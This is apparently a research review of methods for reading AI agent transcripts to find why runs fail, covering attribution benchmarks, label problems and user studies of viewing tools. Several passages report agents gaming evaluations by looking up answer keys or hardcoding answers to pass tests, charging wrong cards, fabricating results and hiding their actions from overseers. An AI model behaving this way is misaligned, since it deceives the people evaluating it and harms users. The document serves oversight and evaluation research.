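Low scores may partly reflect problems with the labels. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 10 and at step 40 skips a check that would have caught the mistake. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed. Under Who&When's rule, the correct answer is step 10, so a model that answers "step 40" gets no credit, although its answer might be just as useful. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that labelling a single step often makes little sense.

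The same paper raises the opposite concern, that a model can score well without understanding the run. It identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confounding factor. In an invented example, the decisive error is at step 3 in 30 of 100 runs. A program that always answers "step 3" would score 30 percent without reading anything, so a model that scored 35 percent would show only a five-point gain from reading. The paper reports gains over such a baseline, which seems a better measure than raw accuracy.

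Who&When is also small. Even on 92 runs, half the total, a score of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Other hand-labelled collections that CatchBench surveys have only about 200 runs each.

Who&When Pro, a newer collection, avoids hand-labelling. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the collection's makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose causes are known by experiment. The labellers of the original Who&When judged the cause after each run had failed, so hindsight could have biased them.

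The errors planted in Who&When Pro may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves, and each run contains only one, while TRAIL's transcripts average almost six. A model that does well on Who&When Pro could still struggle with a run that has several errors, only some of which matter.

### What test scores had hidden

Transcript readers have already been useful for simpler questions than why an agent failed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Benchmark results normally show only whether an agent passed each task. The team used Docent to examine transcripts for how the agents had behaved, including 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks.

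Some passing results were misleading. In eight cases on a web research test, an agent found the answer key online instead of doing the research. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. Some failures were also misleading, since in about 40 percent of failed tasks the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

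Very different failures also get the same score. An agent that gives no answer gets zero, and so does one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Docent found agents that had charged the wrong card in simulated airline bookings.

The most expensive discovery was that the ready-made airline agent supplied with the benchmark, which the team had used in its own experiment, had real test questions among its worked examples. The team learned this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

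Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent by reading a sample of the transcripts it had flagged. This check measures precision but not recall, so agents may have found the answers in more than eight cases.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, re-examined the airline benchmark to see whether its tasks were sound. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They then gave two language models the instructions, transcript, agent's answer and official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

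A review found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could pass five times out of five from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

The rise is weak evidence that the removed tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that agents had reliably passed only 1.6 percent of them, so removing 25 sound but equally hard tasks would have raised the average just as much. Better evidence comes from the hand check and from another team, which had independently reported many of the same faults. The search began with tasks that agents nearly always failed, so it was unlikely to find faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't.

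Kirgis and colleagues argue that even if agents are unreliable, a model reading their transcripts need not be, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The refusal test supports this argument. But it doesn't extend to finding causes, where a model has to work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

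### Many runs and no known fault

Every run in Who&When failed, so a model never has to recognize a run in which nothing went wrong, as an overseer would. The test therefore can't measure false alarms, which determine precision when serious faults are rare. A model that finds a fault in every run would not score lower on Who&When for doing so, but it would be useless for screening a million runs.

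The tests also mostly treat each run separately, whereas in the Hugging Face investigation nobody could understand "PHASEONE" until they had transcripts from the agents that used the name. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system that is closer to what an overseer needs, because it condenses transcripts and writes reports comparing them. But the system assumes a moderate number of tasks, and according to the paper, very large collections may require another way of combining the results.

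Most of the errors in these collections are also unintentional, made by agents that were trying to do their task. An overseer may face agents that hide what they did. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents fabricated results or tried to hide their actions. A model that is good at spotting a misread date may be easy to fool with a false entry in the transcript.

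The hardest difference to remove is that an overseer often doesn't know what to look for. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving the model an "other" category so it can report behaviour nobody anticipated. They also recommend reading runs that look odd from the outside, such as those where an agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Kirgis and colleagues found the faulty airline tasks in a similar way. Both approaches resemble the advice of Woods and colleagues to highlight departures from what is expected, and both require someone to define what is normal.

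### Do people understand more?

A few experiments in 2026 tested whether people understand transcripts better with a new tool. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 seconds with an existing one. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.023), but it mainly shows that people looked things up faster.

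*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested error-finding more directly. Twenty people answered questions about excerpts from ten real coding sessions, shown either as plain terminal output or in a visual display. The paper concludes that the visual display helped them understand what the agent had done and find errors.

These tasks were short. *AgentStepper* (2026), a similar study with 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates, allowed 12 minutes to find a bug. By contrast, researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) reported agent runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and said it was hard to tell how an agent's output had advanced their research.

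It can also be hard to know whether participants were right. *DiLLS* (2026) tested a tool that summarises agents' behaviour in layers, but had no correct diagnoses to compare with participants' answers. Participants were asked to point to supporting evidence, which is a sensible but weak check because people can usually find evidence for a wrong explanation. Nobody tested the diagnoses by using them to repair the agents.

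No published trial appears to have tested whether people make better decisions about agents with an analysis agent than without one. Who&When Pro could supply failed runs with known causes for this, along with the successful runs it was built from. The experimenters could also give participants some deliberately wrong summaries. If participants accepted these as readily as correct ones, they might review runs faster but would still reach the wrong answer whenever a summary was wrong.
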